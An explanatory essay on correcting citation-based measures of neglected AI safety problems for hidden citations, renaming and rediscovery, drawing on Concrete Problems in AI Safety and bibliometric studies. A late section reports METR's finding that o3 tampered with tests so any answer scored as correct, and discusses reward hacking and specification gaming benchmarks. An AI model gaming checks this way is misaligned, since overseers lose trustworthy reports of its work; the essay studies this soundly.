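# Correcting citation-based measures of neglect in AI safety for changes in vocabulary

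## How citations are used to judge that a problem was neglected

Since about 2015, researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing unintended harm, have published lists of problems they considered open and worth solving. The early lists are now old enough to check which problems later researchers took up and which they left alone. Citations are the most readily available evidence. A problem counts as taken up if a later paper cites the list and works on that problem, and it looks neglected if no citing paper does.

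Citations to a list of problems can mismeasure neglect because later authors may work on a listed problem without citing the list, either because they know the problem under another name or because they came across it on their own. Other authors cite a list in their opening paragraph and then write about something else. Correcting the measure means finding the relevant work that doesn't cite the list and excluding citations from papers on other subjects. No published study appears to have done both for an AI safety list, so much of the evidence on whether the correction works comes from mathematics and from bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications.

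### The early lists

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*. The survey is partly for potential grant applicants, and expresses the hope that they will also propose topics it omits. Its questions range from how to prove that a system meets a formal specification to which social structures help people flourish when there is little work. It says that some of these questions are likely to prove less useful or timely than others, and that its authors will try to publish updated versions.

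A year later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) kept to five problems and illustrated each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. "Avoiding negative side effects" means that the robot should not knock over a vase to clean faster. "Avoiding reward hacking" means that a robot rewarded for seeing no mess should not switch off its own vision. "Scalable oversight" requires the robot to treat a stray phone differently from a stray candy wrapper, although it can only rarely ask people what belongs to them. "Safe exploration" allows it to experiment with mopping strategies but not to put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. "Robustness to distributional shift" concerns a robot that learned its habits in an office and now works on a factory floor, where those habits may be dangerous. Olah (2016), announcing the paper in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, called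 most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative" and argued for grounding it in real machine learning research.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) has four headings: robustness (withstanding hazards), monitoring (identifying them), alignment (steering systems toward human values) and external safety (dealing with risks in how people handle the systems, such as cyberattacks). Each heading covers several narrower topics, with a motivation and suggested directions for each. Two of its four authors, Jacob Steinhardt and John Schulman, had also worked on the 2016 list. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), another nonprofit, presented its own 2016 agenda in a talk, *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. Such lists still appear, including *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) and the Singapore AI Safety Institute's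 *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

### Citation tracing, step by step

Citation tracing is a search for follow-up work, meaning later work that tries to answer a problem on a list. The search covers the papers that cite the list and the papers that cite those papers. It takes five steps, and each involves a choice that can change the result.

The analyst begins by choosing a list and deciding what counts as one listed problem. This is easy with *Concrete Problems*, which gives each problem its own numbered section. The 2015 survey is harder to divide because its heading on AI's economic impact contains three subheadings and sixteen numbered questions. Suppose later researchers answered four of the questions, all under the first subheading. An analyst would find nothing neglected when counting headings, two of three problems neglected when counting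 subheadings, and twelve of sixteen when counting questions.

The analyst next collects the citing papers from a scholarly index such as Google Scholar or OpenAlex, and can then repeat the search on the papers found, a procedure called snowballing. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), a review of AI safety research, used snowballing to supplement a keyword search. Snowballing from 11 papers that the reviewers considered highly influential found 117 more, while the keyword search of two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work found 2,666. The reviewers kept only 383 papers, about one in seven, after screening both sets, so the difference between the two totals does not show how many relevant papers snowballing missed. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also warned that their review left out online forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where part of the field does much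 of its discussing. An index that does not cover those forums will miss any follow-up work that exists only there.

The third step is to assign each citing paper to a listed problem, or to none. This requires reading the papers, and some fit two problems. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) faced a similar difficulty when it sorted safety papers from AI companies into eight categories and inferred from the totals that some categories had a low research priority. Several papers on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user too readily, dealt with risky model behavior but had been placed under alignment and other headings, so they had to be listed separately. Such placements can make a category seem to have fewer relevant papers than it does.

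The analyst also needs a rule for deciding whether a paper addresses a problem. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *How we define AI safety tools* requires safety to be the main subject of an article, so an otherwise unrelated article with a short impact assessment does not qualify. A similar rule would work well for citation tracing, requiring the listed problem to be a main subject of the citing paper.

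The analyst then sets a minimum number of follow-up works, perhaps three or ten, since a single workshop paper in ten years is hardly a sign that researchers took up a problem. Some may prefer to require that the follow-up works were themselves cited, but this is a stricter test than it sounds. *Whose fairness?* (2026), a study of 692 papers on bias in AI, found a mean of 93.5 citations per paper and a median of only 9. Requiring at least ten citations would exclude half or more of those papers. If AI safety papers have a similar distribution, which seems likely but is an assumption, the same rule would make many active problems look abandoned.

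Last comes the calculation. The neglect rate is the share of listed problems that fall short of the minimum:

neglect rate = (listed problems with fewer than *k* follow-up works) ÷ (all listed problems)

A problem counts as neglected if it has fewer than *k* follow-up works. In an invented list of five problems, A to E, the analyst finds 40, 12, 5, 1 and 0 follow-up works. With *k* = 1, only E is neglected, so the neglect rate is 20%. The rate rises to 40% with *k* = 3 and 60% with *k* = 10. With only five problems, reclassifying one changes the rate by 20 percentage points. A neglect rate is therefore close to meaningless unless it is reported with *k* and the list of problems.

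### Why a list's total citation count is a poor guide

*Concrete Problems* had 3,661 citations on Google Scholar about nine years after publication, which makes it one of the better-known documents in the field. But that total doesn't show how the citing papers were divided among its five problems. Each problem could have received about 730 of them, or one could have received nearly all and another none. An unknown number of the citing papers may work on none of the five.

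Amodei and colleagues pointed out that safe exploration and distributional shift already had a sizable body of prior work in 2016, while side effects, reward hacking and scalable oversight had less. Someone writing about distributional shift in 2018 could cite plenty of older papers and had little need to cite a list of problems, while someone writing about side effects had fewer alternatives. So even if an analyst divided the 3,661 citations correctly among the five problems, the result would probably understate work on the established topics relative to the newer ones.

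### Missed follow-up and passing citations

Citation tracing can overstate neglect because it misses follow-up work that does not cite the list. It can also understate neglect if the analyst counts passing citations as follow-up. A passing citation is a reference to the list in a paper that does not work on any of the listed problems.

Academic papers commonly cite work in passing. Hendrycks and colleagues open their paper by remarking that researchers recognize the importance of safety, citing two references. Such citations acknowledge that a concern exists but don't show whether anyone is working on a particular problem. An automatic count cannot distinguish them from citations in a paper that builds on the cited work.

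Citation counts can miss follow-up work for several reasons. One is hidden citations, where an author mentions an idea plainly but gives no reference for it. Another is the age of the list. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) reports that 62.2% of the citations in papers on reward modeling, the training of models to score outputs as people would, go to papers less than two years old. In papers on evaluation metrics, the share is 46.8%. A list from 2016 is much older than that. These figures don't show what any of these authors had read, but they mean that a missing citation is weak evidence that nobody is working on the problem.

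Changes of wording cause much of the trouble, and three terms help to keep the cases apart.

Vocabulary drift is change over time in the words a field uses for a problem, or in what those words mean. In 2016, *Concrete Problems* had a separate heading for "robustness to distributional shift". The 2021 list covers much of the same concern under "Black Swan and tail risk robustness", where it calls for benchmarks with unusual and extreme distribution shifts. The heading changed even though two people helped write both documents. Wording can also vary within a document, as in *Concrete Problems*, which uses "scalable supervision" in the abstract and "scalable oversight" in the body.

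Renaming is the narrower case in which later authors know the earlier problem but use a new term for it. For example, *Concrete Problems* cites an earlier author's informal discussion of a version of the side-effects problem under the heading "low impact agents", but uses the term "side effects". If a later paper adopts the new term and cites only *Concrete Problems*, an analyst tracing its citations won't reach the older source without also checking the references in *Concrete Problems*.

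In rediscovery, later authors reach the same problem without knowing about the earlier statement. For example, engineers whose warehouse robot keeps damaging shelves on its way to a package might write a good paper on "collateral damage in task planning" without having heard of the 2016 list. Their paper would not cite the list or share a term with it, so neither a citation trail nor a keyword search would connect the two.

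Two standard measures from information retrieval, recall and precision, quantify these errors. Recall is the share of true follow-up work that a search finds, and precision is the share of what it finds that is true follow-up work. Work that does not cite the list lowers the recall of citation tracing, and passing citations lower its precision. Raising one measure often lowers the other. For example, *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), left out search terms that were too broad to be useful. This protects precision but risks missing relevant papers that use only the broad term.

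The invented list above shows how the errors can change a result. Suppose someone reads every paper carefully and also finds the work that does not cite the list.

| Problem | Citing papers counted as follow-up | Passing citations among them | Follow-up work that does not cite the list | True follow-up work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 15 | 45 |
| B | 12 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
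| D | 1 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For problem A, citation tracing found 30 of the 45 true follow-up works (67% recall), and 30 of the 40 papers it counted were true follow-ups (75% precision). These errors don't affect whether A is judged neglected, because A is far above any sensible minimum, but similar errors can change the result for a problem near the minimum. With a minimum of three, the original count marks D and E as neglected, while the corrected count marks C and E. The neglect rate is 40% both times, so comparing only the rates would miss that the original count was wrong about two of the five problems.

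### What the errors cost

For a person choosing a research topic or a grant, which problems are neglected matters more than what share of them are. These lists are partly meant to influence funding. The Singapore AI Safety Institute, for example, presents its 2026 priorities as the product of a meeting that Singapore organized to drive public and private investment in safety research. A funder who trusted the original count above would pay for new work on D, which already has ten papers under other names, and would pass over C, on which nobody has worked. The grant for D might still do some good, and its holder will probably find the existing papers eventually. The mistake about C is harder to discover because the people who might have noticed the gap are working on other problems.

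Metaculus' *AI Safety ∩ AI/DL Research*, an essay for a forecasting contest, searched for exact phrases in several databases and used their frequency as "a proxy for neglectedness". On the preprint server arXiv, "AI safety" appeared alongside "deep learning" so seldom that the essay judged safety to be about five times more neglected in deep learning than in AI research generally. Its Google Scholar figures point the other way. Results with both phrases made up about 0.066% of all deep learning results, while the corresponding share of AI results was 0.044%. The combined searches returned nothing in OpenAlex, which the essay suggests may be because OpenAlex searches only titles and abstracts. The essay counted phrases rather than citations, but a funder relying on either count would not know whether a low number meant that there was little research or that the search had missed it.

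The amount of work a search can miss has also grown. To help prioritize research, *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to classify every paper accepted at three large machine learning conferences from 2019 through 2026. The share on AI safety rose from 0.3% to 8.3%. A topic that nobody had studied in 2019 may now have a literature, possibly under a name that did not exist then.

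Surveys of the field by well-informed people help, but they have gaps too. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) tried to include early-stage work that is hard to describe, but concedes that it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning work that one can write a paper about. A problem that researchers are still struggling to put into words can therefore be missing from both the surveys and the citation record.

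## Why later work may not cite the list that posed its problem

Work on a listed problem can be missing from the list's citation count for five main reasons. Researchers may treat the problem as common knowledge that needs no reference, or credit a later survey or paper instead. They may know the problem under a new name, or have reached it on their own. They may also cite the list in a forum post or report that citation indexes do not cover. Because these cases leave different evidence, a search that finds one kind of missing work can be useless for finding another.

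### Ideas that become common knowledge

Physicists who write about general relativity seldom cite Einstein's 1915 paper. In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton used the term "obliteration by incorporation" for cases like this, where an idea becomes so much a part of a field's shared knowledge that people stop citing its source. Merton considered this the highest form of acknowledgment, but it reduces citations just as a loss of interest would.

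Meng, Varol and Barabási (2024), in *Hidden citations obscure true impact in science*, measured how often this happens in physics by searching the full text of 708,484 arXiv papers for hidden citations. To match phrases to works, they used a topic model, a statistical method that groups phrases and documents that tend to occur together.

The model took as input the phrases just before each citation to the 9,999 most cited papers in the collection. It sorted 3.6 million pairs of phrase and cited paper into 2,000 topics. A phrase became a "catchphrase" if the model assigned more than 95% of its occurrences to a single topic. For example, the model assigned 1,916 of the 1,919 occurrences of "quantum discord", a measure of correlation between quantum systems, to one topic. A paper became "foundational" if it appeared in more than 5% of a topic's pairs. After removing books and reviews, Meng and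 colleagues had 343 topics (353 in their supplement) and 880 foundational papers. As a check, two specialists each named the most fundamental paper for ten topics, and the model had found the same paper in 18 of the 20 cases.

They then searched for the catchphrases and counted a paper as a hidden citation if it used one but cited none of the topic's foundational papers. On average, a foundational paper had 0.98 hidden citations for every explicit one. Meng and colleagues call their figures for individual papers provisional, because they had to divide each topic's hidden citations among its foundational papers. The ratio also varies widely. The 1981 paper that introduced cosmological inflation had 8.8 hidden citations for each explicit one, while the trend across topics implies only about 1,000 hidden citations for a topic with 5,000 explicit ones, so a few famous papers probably raise the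 average.

In the 127 topics that Meng and colleagues could follow from the beginning, the chance that a paper with the catchphrase also cited a foundational paper fell by about 20% in relative terms (for example, from 50% to 40%) in the 20 years after the foundational paper appeared. The chance was also lower for topics with more mentions (correlation −0.61), but had almost no relation to the number of explicit citations (0.02). If AI safety is similar, citation tracing will miss the largest share of work on the problems that researchers discuss most. Those problems usually have enough citing papers to pass any sensible minimum, so this error should distort the ranking of active problems more than the neglect rate.

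Meng and colleagues found 206 such topics in computer science, including deep reinforcement learning, with much the same patterns as in physics. In medicine, *Quantifying the impact of biobanks and cohort studies* examined 500 biobanks, which store biological samples and health data for research. On average, 41.2% of the articles that mentioned a biobank cited none of its reference papers.

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2022) provide the evidence closest to AI safety in *Detecting and analyzing missing citations to published scientific entities*. They examined 12,278 papers from 14 computer science conferences in 2020, including the largest machine learning conferences. They first built a dictionary linking named results, such as algorithms and datasets, to their source papers. To do this, they searched 8.1 million full-text papers for references in the same sentence as a name, and included the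 name only if it appeared with the same source at least 20 times. They counted a missing citation when a conference paper used a name without listing its source. In a test, the automatic method ranked the right source first only about half the time, so they also checked the sources by hand.

Lin and colleagues found 475 named results in computer science and mathematics with missing citations. More than half were models and algorithms, such as the clustering method k-means, and over a quarter were datasets. The median source paper was 8 years old, which they take as the time a result needs to become accepted knowledge.

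That interpretation is doubtful. The most common age was three years, the mean was 13.9, and the oldest source dated from 1941. Showing that 8 years is a turning point would also require the ages of the results that authors did cite. The figure of 475 is not a rate of omission either, because a result that a thousand papers cite and one omits counts the same as a result that no paper cites. The study does show that omissions can start early. Papers were already failing to cite SpecAugment, a method for training speech recognition systems, a year after its publication.

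### Names that the original authors did not use

Meng and colleagues also checked where the catchphrases came from. For 694 of the 880 foundational papers (78.8%), no catchphrase appeared in the title or abstract. They found full texts for 435 of the papers, and 191 of those (44%) contained no catchphrase. Other researchers had supplied the name later, often from the discoverers' surnames, as with the "Kardar-Parisi-Zhang equation" for the growth of surfaces. About 26% of the foundational papers had a catchphrase of this kind.

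An analyst who searches for follow-up work using a list's own wording may use terms that the field never adopted. The search will find papers that use both the old term and the new one but miss those that use only the new one. Taking search terms from the whole document helps somewhat, since 56% of the available full texts contained a catchphrase, compared with 21% of titles and abstracts. For *Concrete Problems*, this would add "scalable oversight" to the abstract's "scalable supervision".

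For the other 44%, the analyst has to find the later name elsewhere, perhaps in a recent survey or in papers that cite the list. That share could be lower for AI safety lists, because each problem often has a short heading that others can reuse, but the physics result is a good reason to check.

### Credit that goes to a survey or a successor

Many authors who don't cite the original source make an indirect citation, which is a reference to a later work that cites the original. Meng and colleagues looked for such substitutes in the papers with hidden citations. One of their examples was AdS/CFT, a proposed correspondence between theories of gravity and quantum field theories. Fewer than half of the papers that used its catchphrases cited either of the two foundational papers, and the most common substitute was a review that shared authors with both. For a numerical method in quantum physics,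 the most common substitutes were two books.

Convenience explains part of this. Some journals limit the number of references, and one review takes less space than five original papers. *Innovation by Displacement* (2025) notes that review articles can suppress citations to original work. Search tools may strengthen the habit. *The machine use of human beings* (2026) argues that web search and language models favor often-repeated versions of an idea over the original, because search engines rank documents by the links to them and language models absorb claims in proportion to how often they appear in the training text. These tools still turn up *Concrete Problems* because it is famous, but they may miss a little-known agenda from the same year.

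In three of the four example topics, around 60% of hidden citations were two steps from the source, meaning that the paper cited a work that cited a foundational paper. When Meng and colleagues counted these indirect citations as credit, the 20% decline disappeared, and the share of papers that cited the source directly or indirectly rose over time. Part of that rise occurs because each year adds more papers that cite the source and can serve as the link.

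AI safety has obvious substitutes of this kind, such as the 2021 list by Hendrycks and colleagues for anyone working on distributional shift.

### Renaming

The two large studies of missing citations can only detect ideas that kept a recognizable name, so their figures leave out renamed work. Meng and colleagues need a catchphrase that belongs almost entirely to one topic, and Lin and colleagues need a name that often appears beside its source. If researchers replace "low impact agents" with "side effects" and cite the paper that introduced the new term, both methods will match the new name to that paper and record no missing citation.

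The topic model also fails for some of the most thoroughly absorbed ideas. It could not identify "Schrödinger equation" as a catchphrase because physicists now use the phrase beside references to many newer papers. Both studies are also biased toward well-known work. The foundational papers had an average of 434 explicit citations, against 1.4 for all physics papers in the collection, whereas a listed problem that looks neglected has few citing papers or none. The ratio of 0.98 therefore doesn't justify doubling the citation count of every problem on an AI safety list.

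There is some reason to expect that AI safety researchers have renamed many problems. *Innovation by Displacement* describes earlier research on the wording of abstracts, which found that young disciplines vary in their language and mature ones settle on shared jargon. AI safety was young when the early lists appeared, and people came to it from several other fields.

### Rediscovery

Rediscovery is harder to trace because the later authors have no earlier source in mind. Merton also studied this, under the name "multiples". In two well-known cases, Newton and Leibniz independently formulated calculus, and Darwin and Wallace independently formulated the theory of evolution. Garfield (2004) recalls in *The Unintended and Unanticipated Consequences of Robert K. Merton* that Merton's 1961 article on multiples supported his own interest in using a citation index to reveal unwitting replication.

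It is uncertain how often researchers rediscover earlier work. A commentary in The Scientist (2002) cites John Martyn's survey of more than 647 British scientists, which indicated that 22% had missed relevant information that would have saved them time, money or work. Its author knew of no systematic study of how much research is duplicated. Scientists can miss a useful paper without repeating its work, so the 22% figure is weak evidence about the rate of rediscovery. Conditions in AI safety favor rediscovery because safety and ethics researchers work largely apart. Even a famous list does not prevent work from being overlooked, since some of the Erdős problems in mathematics were still recorded as open after someone had published a solution.

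A reference list can't show whether authors rediscovered a problem or chose not to cite a work they knew. *Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias* (2025) proposes comparing a paper's number of readers in Mendeley, a program for storing references, with the number of authors who cited it, to estimate how often people decide not to cite it. The comparison is difficult because a citing paper may have several authors, and nobody knows how many of them had saved the source. Even a good estimate would cover the whole paper, so it could not show which problem on a list a reader had in mind.

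Two methods look for related work through citations instead of words. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) describes each paper with two lists of numbers, one for the work it builds on and one, its "future", for the work that builds on it. Two papers with similar futures may report the same discovery. The method works well for prominent discoveries, because later authors have recognized both papers and built on them. But if hardly any papers cite a listed problem, there is almost no future to compare.

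Ciotti, Bonaventura and colleagues (2015), in *Homophily and missing links in citation networks*, compare reference lists. They take pairs of physics papers that share more references than chance would explain, and treat the absence of a citation between them as a possible omission. To judge chance, they group the cited works by how often other papers cite them. If a group contains *N* works and two papers cite *a* and *b* of them, the probability that they share exactly *x* by chance is:

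P(*x*) = C(*a*, *x*) × C(*N* − *a*, *b* − *x*) ÷ C(*N*, *b*)

If two papers each cite five works from the same group of 1,000, they will share at least one by chance about 2.5% of the time, and at least two only about 0.02% of the time. Chance overlap is more likely in a smaller group. Few works are very highly cited, so sharing one of them is weaker evidence that two papers are related than sharing an obscure paper.

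Shared references can connect two papers that describe a problem in different words, which helps when a problem has been renamed but less when it has been rediscovered. Robotics engineers who arrive at the side-effects problem from warehouse planning, for example, will mostly cite work on warehouse planning, and their references may not overlap with those of any AI safety paper.

### Work that citation indexes miss

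A post on an AI safety forum can link to a list, propose a solution to one of its problems and attract long replies without appearing in a citation index. If a conference paper then develops the post's idea and cites the post but not the list, an index that omits the post won't connect the paper to the list.

Lin and colleagues describe a similar break in the citation record for TensorFlow, a widely used machine learning framework. Its developers published a paper about it in 2016, but some researchers cite only the project's website or code page, which doesn't add to the paper's citation count.

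Indexes have gaps even where formal publication is the norm. In ecology and evolution, *An increasing citation black hole in ecology and evolution* found that an average of 6% of references in 2012 were in online supplements, where citation services did not count them. About 4% of the papers in the physics network of Meng and colleagues had no record in the bibliographic database they used, possibly because the papers had not been formally published or because the matching failed. The gap for AI safety could be considerably larger, since some of its follow-up work exists only as posts and reports. To include that work, an analyst has to search the forums and the organizations' websites directly.

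### Which routes two-step citation tracing repairs

Whether citation tracing with a second step finds a piece of follow-up work depends on why the direct citation is missing.

| Reason for the missing citation | Two steps find the work if | Two steps miss the work if |
|---|---|---|
| Common knowledge | its authors cite any paper that cites the list | they give no related reference |
| Credit to a survey or successor | that survey or successor cites the list | it cites only other surveys |
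| Renaming | its authors cite the paper that introduced the new name, and that paper cites the list | the paper with the new name leaves out the list |
| Rediscovery | its authors cite a paper that cites the list, for some other reason | they draw on a separate literature |
| Publication outside the index | the analyst adds the post or report by hand | the analyst relies on the index alone |

Two-step tracing is therefore most useful when later papers cite a survey or successor instead of the list. The physics figure of around 60% suggests that it could also recover a good part of the work that treats an idea as common knowledge, although the remaining 40% is a large gap for ideas with such recognizable names. A third step would reach papers that cite a survey of surveys. For rediscovered work, searching backward can also help. If a later paper cites both the list and the independent work,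 an analyst can read its reference list to find the work that the forward search missed.

The extra recall comes with much lower precision. The 60% is a share of papers that already mention the idea, so it doesn't measure how many of all the papers two steps away are relevant. If each of the 3,661 works that cite *Concrete Problems* were itself cited 20 times (an invented but modest figure), the second step would return about 73,000 results before duplicates are removed. Many would come from passing citations. For example, a medical imaging paper that mentions *Concrete Problems* in its opening paragraph would bring in every paper that cites it for its imaging work.

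Nobody can read that many papers, so the analyst has to filter them. Filtering by the list's own vocabulary, the obvious choice, would throw out much of the renamed work that the second step recovered.

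## When two works address the same problem, and when only their words match

An analyst who can't rely on a list's vocabulary to judge candidate matches (the later works that a search proposes as follow-up) can't rely much on titles either. Two papers on "safe exploration", for example, can differ on who knows the dangers in advance and how many accidents are acceptable.

Comparing the problems that two works address part by part is more reliable than comparing their wording. The four parts are the system concerned, the failure the authors fear, the assumptions they make, and what would count as an answer.

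In the side-effects problem from *Concrete Problems*, the system is an agent that earns a reward for a task in a large and varied environment. The failure to prevent is damage to something the reward doesn't cover, such as a vase. Amodei and colleagues assume that designers can't identify and penalize every possible disruption. A solution would be a general way to avoid disruptions, preferably one that transfers between tasks.

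The hypothetical warehouse paper on "collateral damage in task planning" addresses the same problem if its robot has to avoid damage that nobody listed in advance. If the engineers give the robot a map of the shelves and a penalty for touching them, the system and the failure are the same, but the problem no longer includes the assumption that made it hard, which is that nobody has specified the damage to avoid.

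### A five-step scale

Many papers match a listed problem in some parts and differ in others, so a yes-or-no label loses information. This scale runs from the closest relation to the most superficial.

| Relation to the listed problem | What the two works share |
|---|---|
| Same question | All four parts, whatever the wording |
| Special case or generalization | The failure, but one work makes stronger assumptions or covers fewer cases |
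| Same method for another purpose | A technique, but neither the failure nor the answer |
| Same topic only | A general subject |
| Same word only | A word or phrase |

Research on side effects raises the same question. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, describes 2018 work by Krakovna and colleagues on agents that prefer to do a task in the way that has the fewest side effects. The 2016 list had proposed this preference in almost the same words.

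Wireheading is a special case of reward hacking in which an agent tampers with whatever computes its reward. For example, a program that plays a board game might alter the sensor that counts its score. Reward hacking also includes cases without tampering, such as when a cleaning robot rewarded for using bleach pours it down the drain. A paper on wireheading alone would not address the second kind of case.

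Empowerment, a measure of how much an agent can influence its surroundings, shows how one method can serve opposite purposes. It is the largest possible mutual information, *I*, between the agent's potential future actions *A* and the state *S* that follows, over all ways *p*(*a*) of choosing the actions:

empowerment = max over *p*(*a*) of *I*(*A*; *S*)

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Researchers often maximize empowerment to get interesting behavior from an agent without external reward. Such an agent might pick up a key because the key lets it reach more of the world. Amodei and colleagues suggested penalizing empowerment instead, to limit side effects.

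They also noted that empowerment is poorly suited to penalizing side effects. A button that cuts power to a million houses adds only one bit of empowerment, because the agent can either press it or not. An agent penalized for empowerment might also destroy a vase to remove the option of breaking it later. A paper on maximizing empowerment could use the same mathematics and most of the same vocabulary as a paper on side effects without helping to fix either flaw.

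Two works can share a topic without addressing the same problem. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, give the example of safe AI for electrical grids, and they excluded papers on such specific applications from their collection of AI safety research. *Concrete Problems* also mentions power grids, so a search could easily return a grid paper that addresses none of its five problems. A match on a word alone is even weaker. For example, "alignment" also appears in "sequence alignment", which means lining up DNA or protein sequences to compare them.

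A work can be follow-up only if it addresses the same question, a special case of it or a generalization of it, and any other match is false. An analyst should judge a work's purpose by the question it can answer, whatever its authors' motives. For scalable oversight, the 2016 list proposed giving an agent its reward in only a random 10% of training episodes and testing whether it learned nearly as quickly as with reward in every episode. A paper reporting this experiment would be follow-up even if the experiment was run to save money and the paper never mentioned safety.

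### Safe exploration and constrained reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. To learn about its environment, the agent has to explore, which means trying actions that don't look best so far. Some of those actions can do lasting damage. Designers can often prevent this with a fixed rule. For example, a robot helicopter can override its learned behavior and climb whenever it gets too close to the ground.

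Amodei and colleagues wrote that such rules work when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. They thought this unlikely for an agent running a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation. They hoped for agents that could predict danger from a little prior knowledge, just as a person who wants to learn about tigers knows to buy a book about them rather than a tiger.

Later researchers have typically approached safe exploration through constrained reinforcement learning, according to *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Ray and colleagues proposed making it the standard formalism, and Amodei is an author of both their paper and the 2016 list. The agent has a reward function *r* and separate cost functions *c*₁ to *c*ₖ, which record unsafe behavior. The best permitted policy, or rule for choosing actions, is:

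π* = arg max *J*ᵣ(π), subject to *J*_cᵢ(π) ≤ *d*ᵢ for every *i*

*J*ᵣ is the average reward of the policy π, *J*_cᵢ is its average cost of type *i*, and *d*ᵢ is a limit that a person chooses.

The system is the same as in the 2016 problem, and so is the feared failure if the limits apply during training. The assumptions differ because someone has to supply the cost functions, which requires knowing what to forbid. Ray and colleagues discuss the objection that constraints only move the problem, because mistakes in the cost functions could make an agent unsafe. They answer that an agent could learn cost functions from human data, and that a rule against striking people should transfer between tasks more easily than a reward for assembling a particular product. This is plausible, but they only conjecture that such rules transfer more easily, and the 18 environments in their benchmark come with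 cost functions already written.

A limit on average cost can also permit rare disasters. If a catastrophe has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.1, a policy that causes a catastrophe in one run in ten meets the limit. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* raises this problem for Mars rovers, for which a single violation may be catastrophic, and proposes a method that satisfies a safety constraint with high probability even during training.

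Other papers relax the requirement in different ways. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) defines safe exploration as satisfying the constraints while the agent explores. But its agent learns about danger from a failure signal, so it must fail a few times during training. That may be tolerable when failure means a robot drops a cup, but not when it means the robot puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

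Surveys also draw the boundaries differently. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) treats "safe" and "constrained" reinforcement learning as synonyms, but separates safe exploration from safe deployment, in which the agent may violate constraints during training as long as it behaves safely afterward. *Structure in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats learning with constraints and safe exploration as two categories. An analyst who relied on survey headings would get different results from each.

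Constrained reinforcement learning is a special case of the 2016 problem when it limits harm during training, because it covers the dangers someone can specify or signal. When it limits only the finished agent's behavior, it still concerns safety but doesn't address exploration.

### Reward hacking in 2016 and in language models

In 2016, "reward hacking" meant an agent finding an easy way to maximize its formal objective while defeating the designer's intent. Amodei and colleagues identified six sources of the problem, including imperfect perception, software bugs and feedback loops. They noted that, from the agent's point of view, an exploit is just part of how the environment works.

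METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) uses "reward hacking" for language models cheating on tasks. METR, which evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's o3 sometimes tampered with the tests of its work. In one case, o3 changed how the scoring program compared two results so that any answer counted as correct.

The feared failure is still that a system scores highly without achieving the intended result, but two other parts of the problem have changed. The first is the system's understanding of what people want. In a well-known earlier case, an agent in a boat-racing game drove in circles collecting power-ups. It had no general knowledge of what the game represented. By contrast, when METR asked o3 whether one of its cheating plans followed the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten.

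The other change is that the models receive no reward for their scores on METR's evaluations. According to METR, they cheat because they learned to do so during training, where cheating earned reward, and carried the habit over to similar tasks.

*Confusion around the term reward hacking* proposes separate names for the two phenomena. In "misspecified-reward exploitation", training reinforces behavior that scores well under the actual reward function *R* but would score badly under *R*′, the reward the developers wanted. Nobody can diagnose this from a model's behavior alone, because it depends on the reward used in training. In "task gaming", a model cheats on a task described to it, whatever the cause.

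Flawed rewards and cheating on tasks often occur together, but either can occur alone. A flawed reward can make a model flatter its users without making it cheat on any task, and training on documents about reward hacking can make a model cheat even if no reward was flawed. METR's explanation of o3's behavior is therefore one of several possible explanations, and if it is wrong, the connection to the 2016 problem is weaker.

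An analyst can classify a paper by the remedy it proposes without settling the cause. METR suggests detecting exploits with a monitor and then repairing the scoring function, which addresses the question posed in the 2016 list. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* suggests making models less intent on appearing successful and more willing to admit failure. That could reduce cheating even where the training reward was sound, so it goes beyond the 2016 problem of faulty objectives.

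Other recent works also divide the subject in different ways. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) separates reward hacking during training from "specification gaming" during deployment. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) applies "reward hacking" to both stages. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) distinguishes four mechanisms under the term:

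- exploiting a learned reward
- exploiting visible tests
- manipulating the environment in which the code runs
- neglecting aspects of quality that nobody measures

A search for the term alone would combine all of these.

Close matches can also be hard to find when an idea is applied in a new setting. The 2016 list included "trip wires" among its remedies. These were deliberate weaknesses that a well-behaved agent would leave alone and that would alert people if an agent exploited them. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes ImpossibleBench, a 2025 benchmark that gives coding agents tasks whose tests contradict their instructions, so an agent can pass all the tests only by breaking a rule. ImpossibleBench measures cheating without stopping the agent, but the idea is much the same, and a search for "trip wires" could easily miss it.

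### How "AI alignment" came to cover different problems

The term "AI alignment" has changed even more. According to *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, an essay by a researcher in the field, it originally meant the technical problem of building an AI system that people can safely trust with power. Most AI researchers paid little attention to that problem until GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 could translate words if a user started a suitable list for it to continue, but it didn't reliably follow instructions. Training such models to follow instructions made them useful products, and researchers came to use "alignment" to mean getting language models to do what people want.

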